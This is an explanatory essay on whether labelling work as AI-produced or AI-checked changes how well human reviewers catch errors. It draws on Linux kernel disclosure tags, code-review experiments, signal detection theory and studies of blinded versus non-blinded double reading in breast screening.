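# Does telling reviewers that AI was involved help them find errors?

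## What a reviewer can be told about earlier work

Organisations that use AI often have a human reviewer look for errors in what it has written or checked before anyone relies on the result. A review chain is any sequence in which one party produces or checks work and a later party checks it. Review chains are much older than AI. Publishers employ copy editors, universities have second markers, and many breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. When a chain includes AI, somebody has to decide whether to tell the reviewer, and that decision could change how many errors the reviewer finds.

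A source label is a statement to a reviewer that a person or an AI did an earlier step of the work. For example, a programmer might ask an AI coding assistant to stop a shop's website from retrying failed payments forever. The assistant writes forty lines of code that pass the tests but can make a customer pay twice. The programmer sends the change for code review to a colleague, who reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for more work. The colleague may see a note that an AI wrote the code, which is a source label, or may see no note and assume the programmer wrote it. The colleague's chance of catching the double payment may depend on that note, even though the code is the same.

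### Who made it, who checked it, and what the check concluded

A note on the payment change could disclose that an AI wrote the code or that an AI checked it. It could also give the verdict, meaning what the earlier checker concluded, such as "no problems found" or, in other fields, "recall this woman" or "5 out of 10". People regularly confuse these three kinds of information, though a reviewer has different reasons to care about each.

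From January 2026, guidance for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch (a proposed code change) that AI tools had helped with. By the summer, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance gave "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse" as its model. LLM stands for large language model, and Coccinelle and Sparse are code-analysis tools. The line could therefore name the likely author of the code and two programs that checked it, but omit what the checks found. According to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of kernel bug fixes, "LLM" might also refer to finding the bug, locating its origin, or reviewing the patch rather than writing it. A reviewer has reason to read the new lines carefully if an AI wrote the patch, but more reason to question whether the bug is real if an AI only found it and a person wrote the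 fix.

Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, suggested a more exact form of the tag in the discussion that Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, opened, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]" for one patch and "LLM [triage, tests]" for another. This would have separated making from checking, but would still not have given the result of the checking. The maintainers instead removed the tag from the guidance in October. Layton had proposed the removal in July, and one reason he gave was that it was not clear why the project wanted the information.

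The kernel also uses AI to check patches that no AI wrote. In March, Gushchin (2026) announced Sashiko, an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Because only the verdict differs between patches, a maintainer learns nothing about a particular patch from the fact that an AI checked it.

The best example of a label that discloses only origin comes from an experiment at Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code. The message above each piece ended, at random, with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The experiment compared these two labels, with no unlabeled condition. Almost 98% of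 the engineers used AI to write code at least occasionally, so a reviewer who saw no note might well have assumed AI was used anyway.

Whether an AI made a change is also rarely a yes-or-no question. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one change can contain human scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. A label on the whole change doesn't show this mix. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of how reviewers judge AI-authored contributions, acknowledges that a strict line between AI-assisted and AI-authored code is hard to observe during review.

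### What an organiser can hide

How far anyone can keep these facts from a reviewer depends on the task.

| Task | What the reviewer must see | Can the organiser hide who made it? | Can the organiser hide who checked it? | Can the organiser hide the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reading | The images | No author to hide | Yes | Yes |
| Grading | The student's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the first marker writes on a separate sheet |
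| Translation | The original and the translation | Yes | Yes | In part: earlier corrections stay in the text |
| Code review | The code | Yes, but colleagues often guess | Yes | Yes, if the tool holds back earlier comments |

Mammogram reading allows the cleanest separation between a review and the earlier work, because in principle the second reader can work from the images alone, without knowing who read them first or what that reader thought. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe a software setting in the English screening programme that shows the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Reading is blinded when this setting is on and non-blinded when it is off. The blinding is imperfect, since a determined reader could look through the paper notes, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader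 bias in breast cancer screening* mentions that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves.

The second mammogram reader starts from the same images as the first, but a code reviewer has to start from the earlier party's solution, because that is what is under review, and may never think of a different one. The organiser can hide only who or what wrote the code.

Reviewers can also sometimes guess who wrote a change when the author's name is hidden. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues gave 300 Google engineers a browser extension that removed authors' names from the review tool, and collected reports on 5,217 reviews. In ordinary reviews, mostly of changes by people on the same team, the engineers named the author correctly 76.6% of the time. They did so only 4.6% of the time in reviews of coding style, for which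 Google picks reviewers at random from a large pool.

It is less clear whether reviewers can recognise AI-generated code in the same way. Chehab (2026), a kernel maintainer replying to a proposal to drop the tag, finds careless AI patches easy to recognise by their florid descriptions, useless comments and random renaming of variables. But Jarmak reports a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising generated code without help. Both could be true, since Chehab is talking about bad patches, and a maintainer can't count good AI patches they never suspected. Without a label, some reviewers will still guess whether AI was involved, and some of them will guess wrong.

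### Flagging more is not reviewing better

Whether a label helps reviewers depends on how it changes their hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 code changes, 10 faulty and 90 sound. Without a label, the reviewer flags 6 of the faulty changes and 9 of the sound ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%.

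Suppose that the reviewer flags 8 of the 10 faults when the code is labeled as AI-written. This may not be an improvement, because a reviewer who flagged all 100 changes without opening any of them would catch all 10.

Two quantities from signal detection theory distinguish the possibilities. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag items. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before flagging an item. People can shift their criterion at will. For example, a reviewer who has just let through an expensive bug will probably flag items on weaker evidence for a while, without getting better at telling faulty items from sound ones. The table gives four ways the label might change the results.

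| Condition | Faults flagged (of 10) | Sound items flagged (of 90) | Discrimination | Readiness to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6 | 9 | Starting level | Starting level |
| Label, reviewer less tolerant | 8 | 22 | Same | Higher |
| Label, reviewer more perceptive | 8 | 9 | Better | About the same |
| Label, reviewer more tolerant | 4 | 3 | About the same | Lower |
| Label, reviewer less perceptive | 4 | 9 | Worse | About the same |

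The less tolerant reviewer and the more perceptive one have the same hit rate of 80%. But the less tolerant reviewer catches 2 more faults than before while raising 13 more false alarms, each of which makes an author defend code that was fine. This reviewer's d′ is about 1.5 both before and after. The extra false alarms can be well worth accepting where a missed fault means a security hole. This is still only a change of policy, and a manager could get it without any label by telling reviewers to be stricter.

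Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about research on sustained attention, where for decades investigators counted only how many targets people detected. A falling detection rate can mean that people see less well or that they have become more reluctant to respond, and the count of detections alone cannot show which. They also warn that false alarms that start near zero have no room to fall, so a more reluctant observer looks just like a less able one. Any code-review experiment has the same problem if it plants bugs and counts how many of them reviewers find, but ignores what reviewers say about the correct code.

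### More scrutiny or more deference

Some people expect a source label to make reviewers look harder. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, wanted the kernel to stop requiring disclosure, but granted that even a bare "Assisted-by: LLM" gives a "careful review" signal to those who want one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' posts, proposes that scepticism toward AI code makes review deeper, and so more effective and slower. This is plausible because AI-written code may fail in ways that a colleague's code rarely does, and a reviewer who knows its origin can look for those failures. The developers in Tang's study searched and verified more once they knew that the code was generated. They also repaired it better, but their mental workload was heavier.

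The label may instead encourage automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. A reviewer who has approved fifty good changes from the same assistant may see its name on the fifty-first and relax. Jarmak argues that this can happen without laziness, because reading every branch and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve", so skimming is rational when a missed defect feels remote. Jarmak also worries that maintainers may treat a warning badge as a substitute for testing, as if disclosing that a machine wrote the code fulfilled their duty. And if nearly every change carries the badge, reviewers may stop noticing it. The practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* fear that the volume of changes will have a similar effect, with more than anyone can read and reviews that become "performative".

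A reviewer who knows the earlier verdict is also subject to anchoring, which draws their judgement towards a value or verdict they have already seen. For example, a marker who would have given an essay 8 out of 10 might give it 6 after seeing that a colleague gave it 5. Anchoring can occur even when the reviewer does not know who or what gave the verdict, whereas automation bias depends on the reviewer believing that a machine was involved and can occur when they have not seen a verdict. An experiment that compares reviewers shown "the AI found no problems" with reviewers shown nothing therefore cannot separate the two effects.

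An experiment would settle the question if it gave reviewers the same items with labels attached at random, and the experimenters knew in advance which items were faulty. The strongest support for the scrutiny view would be a rise in the hit rate without a rise in the false-alarm rate, as with the more perceptive reviewer in the table. If both rise, reviewers have become less tolerant, which is a much weaker success and could also result from plain dislike of machines. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which engineers rejected patches with a machine label more often than patches with a human one, but a rejection count alone can't distinguish vigilance from prejudice. A fall in the hit rate would support the deference view, whether reviewers have begun to accept everything or have stopped looking closely. Reviewers who defer to the AI's verdict can be recognized because they miss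 the errors it missed and also repeat its false alarms.

A third possibility is that the label changes nothing. Chehab holds that how a developer produced a patch doesn't matter so long as it "passes my review criteria", and a reviewer who really works that way would get the same results with or without a label. In their experiment, Butler and colleagues detected no effect of the AI sentence on ratings of the code and its author or on the number of comments. Three of their four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the number of bugs reviewers found was not among the outcomes. The result therefore counts against prejudice in that workforce but doesn't show whether the label helps reviewers find errors.

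### How far mammograms can stand in for code

Double reading of mammograms offers evidence that software mostly lacks. Two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually decides, which is called arbitration. A biopsy, or a cancer that appears in the years after a clear result, tends to show whether the decision was right, whereas a fault in a program can go unnoticed indefinitely. The samples are also large. Cooper and colleagues had records for 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, and the second reader was blinded to the first opinion for 34.2% of them. Second readers agreed more often with a recall when they could see it. The word "independently" can mislead in this literature, because Cooper and colleagues apply it to all of these readings, including the roughly two-thirds in which the second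 reader could see the first reader's decision.

But both readers in that study were trained people, and the study varied whether a reader knew of a verdict. So it provides evidence about anchoring, but doesn't directly test what happens when a reviewer learns that a machine did the earlier work.

Few studies vary whether reviewers know the source of the work they check. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) is one. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for 220 women. For each case, a random draw decided whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and a separate draw decided whether the second reader would know which. The researchers had to show all marks as identical plain boxes, because the way a mark was drawn could have revealed that the first reader was an AI. Second readers corrected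 more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person (19.1% against 13.6%).

This result is encouraging for the scrutiny view, with some reservations. The second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment measures what a source label adds when a verdict is already visible. They had also received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, which is more than most labels offer. And 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the English programme, which may well have made the readers more alert than usual.

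Even a perfect version of that study would differ from code review in a larger way. An AI that reads a mammogram gives an opinion on it. Knowing that the opinion came from an AI gives a second reader a reason to trust it more or less, and they can check it against the images. When an AI writes code, it produces the work under review, including any faults, and the reviewer has no separate image to check the code against.

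## What theory predicts a label will do

A code reviewer who feels slightly uneasy about a change has to decide whether to flag it. The decision depends partly on how often similar changes turn out to be faulty and how much harm a missed fault would do. A source label can change the reviewer's estimate of how often such changes are faulty, and signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much more or less readily the reviewer should then flag them.

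### How much evidence is enough

Let p be the fault rate, meaning the share of items that are faulty. Passing an item risks a miss, and flagging it risks a false alarm. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes down should flag an item when

P(faulty, given the evidence) × cost of a miss > P(sound, given the evidence) × cost of a false alarm.

Bayes' rule splits these probabilities into what the reviewer believed before opening the item and what the evidence adds. The part that the evidence adds is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier this evidence would be from a faulty item than from a sound one. After some rearranging, the rule is to flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

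β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same rule from gains and losses and points out that its two halves often conflict. Airport screeners have reason to demand strong evidence because they almost never encounter a bomb, but also to act on weak evidence because missing one would be a disaster.

If 10% of code changes are faulty and a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, β is 9 × 1/5, or 1.8. To get from there to a hit rate, we need a model of the evidence. The equal-variance model treats the reviewer's impression of each item as a single number. For sound items these numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for faulty items they follow a curve of the same width centred on d′. The likelihood ratio at a value x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2), which equals β at the cut-off

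x = d′/2 + ln β / d′.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, about the same as the one who caught 6 faults in 10 in the earlier example, the best cut-off is 0.75 + 0.59/1.5, or 1.14. About 64% of faulty changes and 13% of sound ones lie above it.

Now an "AI-generated" label appears on the change. The table shows what the same reviewer should do if they think AI-written changes are faulty more often than usual, and what they should do if they think the AI is more reliable than their colleagues.

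| Fault rate the reviewer expects | β | Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (label suggests a reliable source) | 3.8 | 1.64 | 44% | 5% |
| 10% (no label) | 1.8 | 1.14 | 64% | 13% |
| 30% (label suggests an unreliable source) | 0.47 | 0.24 | 90% | 40% |

Discrimination is 1.5 in every row, so two sensible reviewers can respond to the same label in opposite directions just because they disagree about how good AI code is. An experiment that averaged their responses might find no effect.

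Moving the cut-off from 1.14 to 0.24 leads the reviewer to catch more faults, but whether the shift is an improvement depends on whether the new expectation is true. Suppose each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of 5. If 30% of the labeled changes are faulty, the shift reduces the total penalty per 100 changes from about 63 to 44. If the fault rate is still 10%, the shift raises the total from about 29 to 42.

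The formula also implies that a label should matter less to better reviewers, because d′ divides the term that contains the fault rate. These reviewers can already tell most of what they need from the code. If a reviewer with a d′ of 3 goes from expecting a fault rate of 10% to expecting 30%, their hit rate should rise only from 90% to 96%, and their false-alarm rate from 4% to 11%.

### What people do when targets are rare

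Reviewers don't calculate β, and Landy cites evidence that people set their criterion badly when faulty and sound items are far from equally common, as in most review work. But people do seem to shift it in the direction the formula predicts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for targets such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour in a scan or a letter T among Ls. Each comparison was between displays where about half held a target and displays where at most 30% did. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while d′ showed no reliable change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high. The effect on misses can still be big. In a simulated baggage search mentioned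 in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold.

Many of the people in these experiments had learned from experience that targets were rare, and the shift was larger when they got feedback after every display. A source label is only a statement, usually a vague one, so experiments that changed what people were told without changing the items are more relevant.

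In *Great expectations* (2021), Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff changed one sentence of the instructions, telling 45 students that each display would contain one or two targets and 39 others that it would contain "up to 2". Every display contained at least one. The students who thought a display might be empty found 70% of the hard targets that appeared alone, against 83% for the others, and wrongly clicked on fewer distractors (3.2% against 5.8%). They also gave up sooner on displays where they missed a hard target, after 9.4 seconds instead of 13.7. The gap lasted through all nine blocks of the experiment. The students got no feedback, so those who expected few targets had no reason to change their minds when they found few. Cox and colleagues tested one group after the other rather than assigning students at random, which weakens the result a little. Code reviewers also rarely hear about the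 bugs they miss, so a first impression of AI code could persist in the same way.

A patient's history is the nearest thing to a source label in this literature, because it describes where an image came from but not what is on it. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) gave 33 radiologists the same 47 chest X-rays with different histories. The radiologists wrongly flagged more healthy images when the history mentioned previous cancer than when it described a visa applicant, but they did not find significantly more of the real nodules. Only 10 of the images had a nodule, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase in the number found.

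Reviewers' past experience may also outweigh the expectations a label creates. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters removing explosive cylinders from a virtual building. Those who had trained with about six hazards per building kept removing too many harmless cylinders when the number of hazards fell to about two, even though the researchers had correctly told them it would fall. A reviewer who spent a year correcting a bad coding assistant's errors may well go on flagging too much when a better one replaces it, regardless of the version shown on the label.

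### How a label could make the search better

All of this concerns the criterion, but a label would be more valuable if it raised d′. In the running example, with a fault rate of 10%, raising d′ from 1.5 to 2 increases the hit rate at the best criterion from 64% to 76% and lowers the false-alarm rate from 13% to 10%.

A label might help by making reviewers wary, so that they spend longer on the work. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and told most of them a different number of abnormal images each time. The radiologists looked longer and at more places when they expected more abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalysed this study and a similar one, puts the time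 spent on each normal image at 8–10 seconds for the lowest stated rate and 17–18 seconds for the highest. Yet Reed and colleagues measured no change in accuracy. With 22 readers in three groups they could have missed a small change, but doubling the time clearly did not make a large difference. A wary reviewer may spend the extra time rereading lines they had already understood.

Knowing what to look for seems more promising. In the payment example, a reviewer who knows that the assistant often forgets what happens when a request arrives twice will check the retry logic first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and distinguishes a person's access to the relevant cues from their ability to detect them. A source label adds no cues to the code, so it can help only with detection, and only if the reviewer already knows, or learns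 from the label, how this kind of source tends to fail.

Knowing which errors to expect can make other errors harder to find. *Conditional probability modulates visual search efficiency* reports that people who knew a target's probable colour searched more efficiently for targets of that colour and less efficiently for others. They benefited only when the experimenters had explained the pattern, and did not learn it on their own. The experiments measured speed, but under time pressure slower searching could easily lead to misses. A reviewer looking for invented function names might overlook an ordinary off-by-one error.

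Marking where to look may also help. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, drew a yellow box around every letter in a display, so the boxes did not reveal which letter was the target. People missed fewer of the faintest targets, mainly because they looked at places they would otherwise have skipped. By analogy, labeling the specific lines an AI wrote might help reviewers more than labeling the whole change, though finding letters on a noisy background is very different from reviewing code.

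### Two readers who miss the same faults

A second reader helps by catching faults that the first reader missed. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Suppose instead that the second reader sees the first reader's verdicts and adopts the first reader's "clear" in half of the cases where it is wrong. In the other half, they read the item properly and miss 20% as before. The pair then misses 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, three times as many.

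A source label can affect this calculation by changing how often the second reader adopts the verdict. If the label "read by AI" led them to adopt a wrong "clear" 70% of the time instead of 50%, joint misses would rise to about 15%. If it made them suspicious and the figure fell to 20%, joint misses would fall to about 7%. The label can't affect a reader in this way if they can't see the verdict.

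The 4% is a best case even when readers are blinded, because some faults are hard for everybody. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people search the same displays twice without telling them the displays were repeated. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If people always miss the same targets, it should equal the smaller of the two rates. Misses were almost entirely random with clear letters on a plain background, but a mixture with faint letters on a noisy one. Two different people probably share fewer misses than one person searching twice. Still, a pair of readers could jointly miss 12% of faults without having seen each other's verdicts, so to show deference, an experiment has to compare non-blinded readers with blinded ones on the same items.

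Independence also adds false alarms. If two independent readers each wrongly flag 10% of sound items, and the organisation acts on anything either reader flags, it acts on 19% of sound items. Screening programmes use arbitration partly to reduce this number.

### When it is reasonable to follow a verdict

An earlier verdict is evidence that changes the probability of a fault, so agreeing with it is not always a failure. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) works this out for a person helped by an alert system. If an item sets off the alert, the person should replace the general fault rate in β with the rate among items that set it off. Otherwise, they should use the rate among items that did not.

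If 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, a first checker who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound items will clear 20 faulty items and 810 sound ones. An item marked "clear" then has a 2.4% chance of being faulty. Our reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, who knows these figures and whose own impression is independent of the checker's, should raise the cut-off to about 2.1. They will then catch only 26% of the faults that the first checker missed, whereas a blinded reviewer would catch 64%.

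This reviewer minimises the expected harm from mistakes given everything they know, without laziness or bias. They also do better on the items that the first checker flagged. An ideal reviewer can never expect to do worse by seeing a verdict, since they could always ignore it, so an organisation needs some other reason to blind the second reading. It may want that reading specifically to find the faults that the first one missed, and plan to combine the two verdicts itself. Or it may doubt that people combine evidence well. That doubt has some support. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

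For grades and other numbers, a simple model of anchoring is a weighted average:

final judgement = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × verdict seen.

The marker who would have given 8 out of 10 but settled on 6 after seeing a colleague's 5 put a weight, w, of two-thirds on the colleague's mark. When both judgements are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best w is the variance of one's own errors divided by the sum of the two variances. Equally accurate markers should use one half. A marker who is typically off by 2 points, working after a colleague who is typically off by 1, should use 4/5. Bednarik and Schultze's *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares weighting with two simpler strategies, taking the plain average and choosing whichever judgement seems better. Weighting can't do worse than these if the marker knows how accurate each party is, because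 both are special cases of it. A marker who misjudges the accuracies can do worse, and a source label may correct that misjudgement or cause it.

People usually follow advice less than they should. In the standard experiment, someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. So the description of a source changes w, the weight people give its advice, but not enormously. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) found a higher average weight, 0.58, among contestants on a Norwegian television game show. They had asked for the advice and were playing for money in front of an audience, so the usual reluctance to follow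 advice may not carry over to every setting.

In these experiments, people write down their own estimate before they see the advice, but in non-blinded marking, a second marker who sees the first marker's 5 before reading has no independent judgement to average with it. Suppose the 5 makes the essay look weaker, so the second marker judges it a 7 instead of an 8. The marker then sensibly splits the difference and writes down 6. They believe they gave their colleague's grade a weight of one half, but the real weight was two-thirds. If the university then averages the two grades, the first marker's opinion has counted three times, in the second marker's reading, in the compromise and in the final average. The student gets 5.5, where blinded marking would have given 6.5.

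### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter can't observe a criterion or a blind spot directly, so both have to be inferred from hits and false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as criteria set wrongly in opposite directions. Its formula for d′ converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who finds all of three planted bugs would get an infinite d′, so the paper uses a standard correction that adds half a hit and divides by one more than the number of bugs, which turns 100% into 87.5%. Three bugs per reviewer are too few to say much about any one person.

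Calculating d′ can reveal deference that looks like caution. Suppose our reviewer approves half of the labeled changes without opening them and reads the rest as usual. Hits fall from 64% to 32% and false alarms from 13% to 6%, as if the reviewer had become more reluctant to flag. But a reviewer who was only more reluctant, and caught 32% of faults, would flag only about 2% of sound changes. Skipping half the changes lowers the reviewer's d′ from 1.5 to about 1.1.

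This inference depends on the two bell curves having the same width. If faulty items vary more than sound ones, which is likely when some bugs are glaring and others subtle, a change in criterion alone will also change the calculated d′ slightly. Experimenters can check whether the widths are equal by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. The table assumes equal widths. Its rows compare reviewers who see a source label with reviewers who don't, except the row on following a verdict, which compares non-blinded reviewers with blinded ones.

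| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed criterion: reviewer expects more faults | Up | Up | Same | Larger shift in reviewers with a low d′ |
| Changed criterion: reviewer expects fewer faults | Down | Down | Same | Larger shift in reviewers with a low d′ |
| Better search | Up | Same or down | Up | Largest gains on faults typical of the named source |
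| Deference to the source: reviewer checks less | Down | Same or down | Down | Less time per item, some items unopened |
| Deference to a verdict | Up on faults the earlier checker flagged, down on faults it cleared | Up on sound items the earlier checker flagged, down on the rest | Up or down, depending on the earlier checker's accuracy | Reviewer repeats the earlier checker's misses and false alarms |
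| No effect | Same | Same | Same | Individual reviewers stay put too, so opposite shifts are not cancelling out |

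## Breast screening with and without sight of the first reader's opinion

Breast screening is the best setting to test whether human readers repeat a colleague's misses and false alarms when they can see that colleague's opinion. In some programmes, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion in certain months or centres but not in others, and researchers followed the women for two or three years to see who developed cancer.

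### How two opinions become one decision

Women in the English programme have a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram. Both may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. According to Cooper and colleagues, the first reader chooses whether the software hides their opinion from the second reader (blinded reading) or shows it (non-blinded reading), and the second reader can change the setting while working.

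When the readers disagree, the programme needs a rule. It could recall every woman whom either reader wants to recall. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) calls this the "or" rule, or "believe the positive". ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, describes arbitration and discussion between the readers as ways to limit the extra false alarms. In England, *Arbitration guidance* allows either a single third reader or a small panel to decide. Some English services also arbitrate when both readers have seen an abnormality, to keep recalls down.

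*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced this to 4.08%, less than the first readers would have recalled on their own. The programme still found more cancers than they would have, because 627 of the 7,055 cancers it detected (8.9%) were spotted only by the second reader.

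An arbiter can also clear a woman who has cancer. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (2004) that a panel may miss some of the cancers among mammograms on which readers disagree. Arbiters also usually know what the readers disagreed about. In Scotland, for example, they see both earlier assessments along with the images, so those assessments can still influence their decision. Geijer and Geijer describe an alternative called pseudo-arbitration, in which a third reader casts the deciding vote without knowing what the dispute is. They cite a 1978 experiment in which eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays, and pseudo-arbitration reduced errors by 37%, more than any other way of combining their opinions.

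### What a blinded second reader adds

The Dutch programme has used the "or" rule with blinded reading, which makes the second reader's contribution easy to count. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screens in the south of the Netherlands. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

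About one in seven or eight of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in five of the first reader's recalls. This is expected, since the first reader had already picked out most of the obvious cases. The extra cancers also tended to be less dangerous. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some might never have harmed the woman, so the count of 82 extra cancers probably overstates the health benefit of a second reader.

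These counts also show that two blinded readers often miss the same cancers. Over about two years, doctors found 866 cancers, including 162 found between screening rounds. The first readers caught 616 of the 866, or 71%, and missed 250. The second readers caught 82 of those 250, but would have been expected to catch about 178 if they were equally good and their misses were independent of the first readers' misses.

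Part of this shortfall has nothing to do with the readers, because some of the later cancers were probably invisible on the original images or hadn't yet developed. But the two radiologists also shared a source of information. In the Dutch programme, the radiographer who takes the images notes whether she would recall the woman, and both radiologists could see that note. If the radiographer's "no" made both of them less attentive, they would have missed the same cancers even though neither saw the other's verdict.

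Coolen and colleagues compared two readers with one, so their study can't show how much less the second reader would have contributed after seeing the first reader's opinion.

### Alternating months in the Netherlands

An earlier Dutch study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), made that comparison using 87,487 screens from July 2009 to July 2011. The region switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month, which gave 44,491 blinded and 42,996 non-blinded screens. Whenever the readers disagreed, the programme referred the woman to hospital.

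Switching by month is nearly as good as assigning women at random, because a woman's chance of having cancer shouldn't depend on the month of her appointment. But the readers knew whether opinions were being shown that month, and this may have changed how they worked, apart from any effect of seeing the opinion itself. For example, a first reader might take more or less care when a colleague is about to see the result.

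The hit rate, which screening researchers call sensitivity, was 83% with blinded reading and 76% with non-blinded reading. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). When reading was blinded, the programme also referred more women (3.3% of those screened, against 2.8%) and produced more false alarms (2.6% of those screened, against 2.2%).

The difference in the number of cancers found at screening is less clear. Screening found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women with blinded reading and 6.5 with non-blinded reading, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The hit rate differed reliably even though this number did not, because the hit rate also depends on the cancers that screening missed. Cooper and colleagues, discussing the study, report 1.5 of these per 1,000 women after blinded reading and 2.1 after non-blinded reading. The total was almost the same in the two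 groups (8.9 and 8.6 per 1,000), but blinded readers found a larger share at screening. Neither the difference in cancers found nor the difference in cancers missed is very convincing alone, but together they are fairly strong evidence.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues reported that, for every 1,000 women screened, blinded reading led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer found later, and 4.4 more recalls. Biopsies that found no cancer also increased, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women screened for those guided by ultrasound and from 4.7 to 5.9 for those guided by X-ray. The researchers thought the benefits outweighed the harms and recommended blinded reading.

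Blinded pairs were more willing to recall, but they may also have been slightly better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, since their d′ comes to about 2.9, compared with 2.7 for non-blinded pairs. Each group had fewer than 400 cancers, which is too few to be sure about a difference of 0.2.

### More than a million women in England

The English comparison is much larger, but its design is weaker. Of the 43 centres that Cooper and colleagues studied, 23 almost always used non-blinded reading, 14 almost always used blinded reading, and only 6 used a real mixture of the two. Most of the comparison is therefore between centres, which may also differ in their staff and the women they screen.

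The clearest result is that second readers chose recall more often when they could see that the first reader had. Among women at their first screen, second readers agreed with a recall decision 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% of the time when they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference, with second readers recalling 2.32% of these women when they could see it and 2.33% when they couldn't.

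So English second readers seem to have followed some recalls but no clears. In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith called this kind of copying "alliterative error". He meant both missed abnormalities and false alarms that are repeated in the next radiologist's report. The English data fit only the copying of false alarms. One possible reason is that a second reader who sees a recall expects to find something, and people who look for an abnormality in a breast image will often find a candidate. A "clear" only confirms what the reader already expects of about 95% of women. Cooper and colleagues recorded decisions and didn't observe how anyone read, so this is only a guess.

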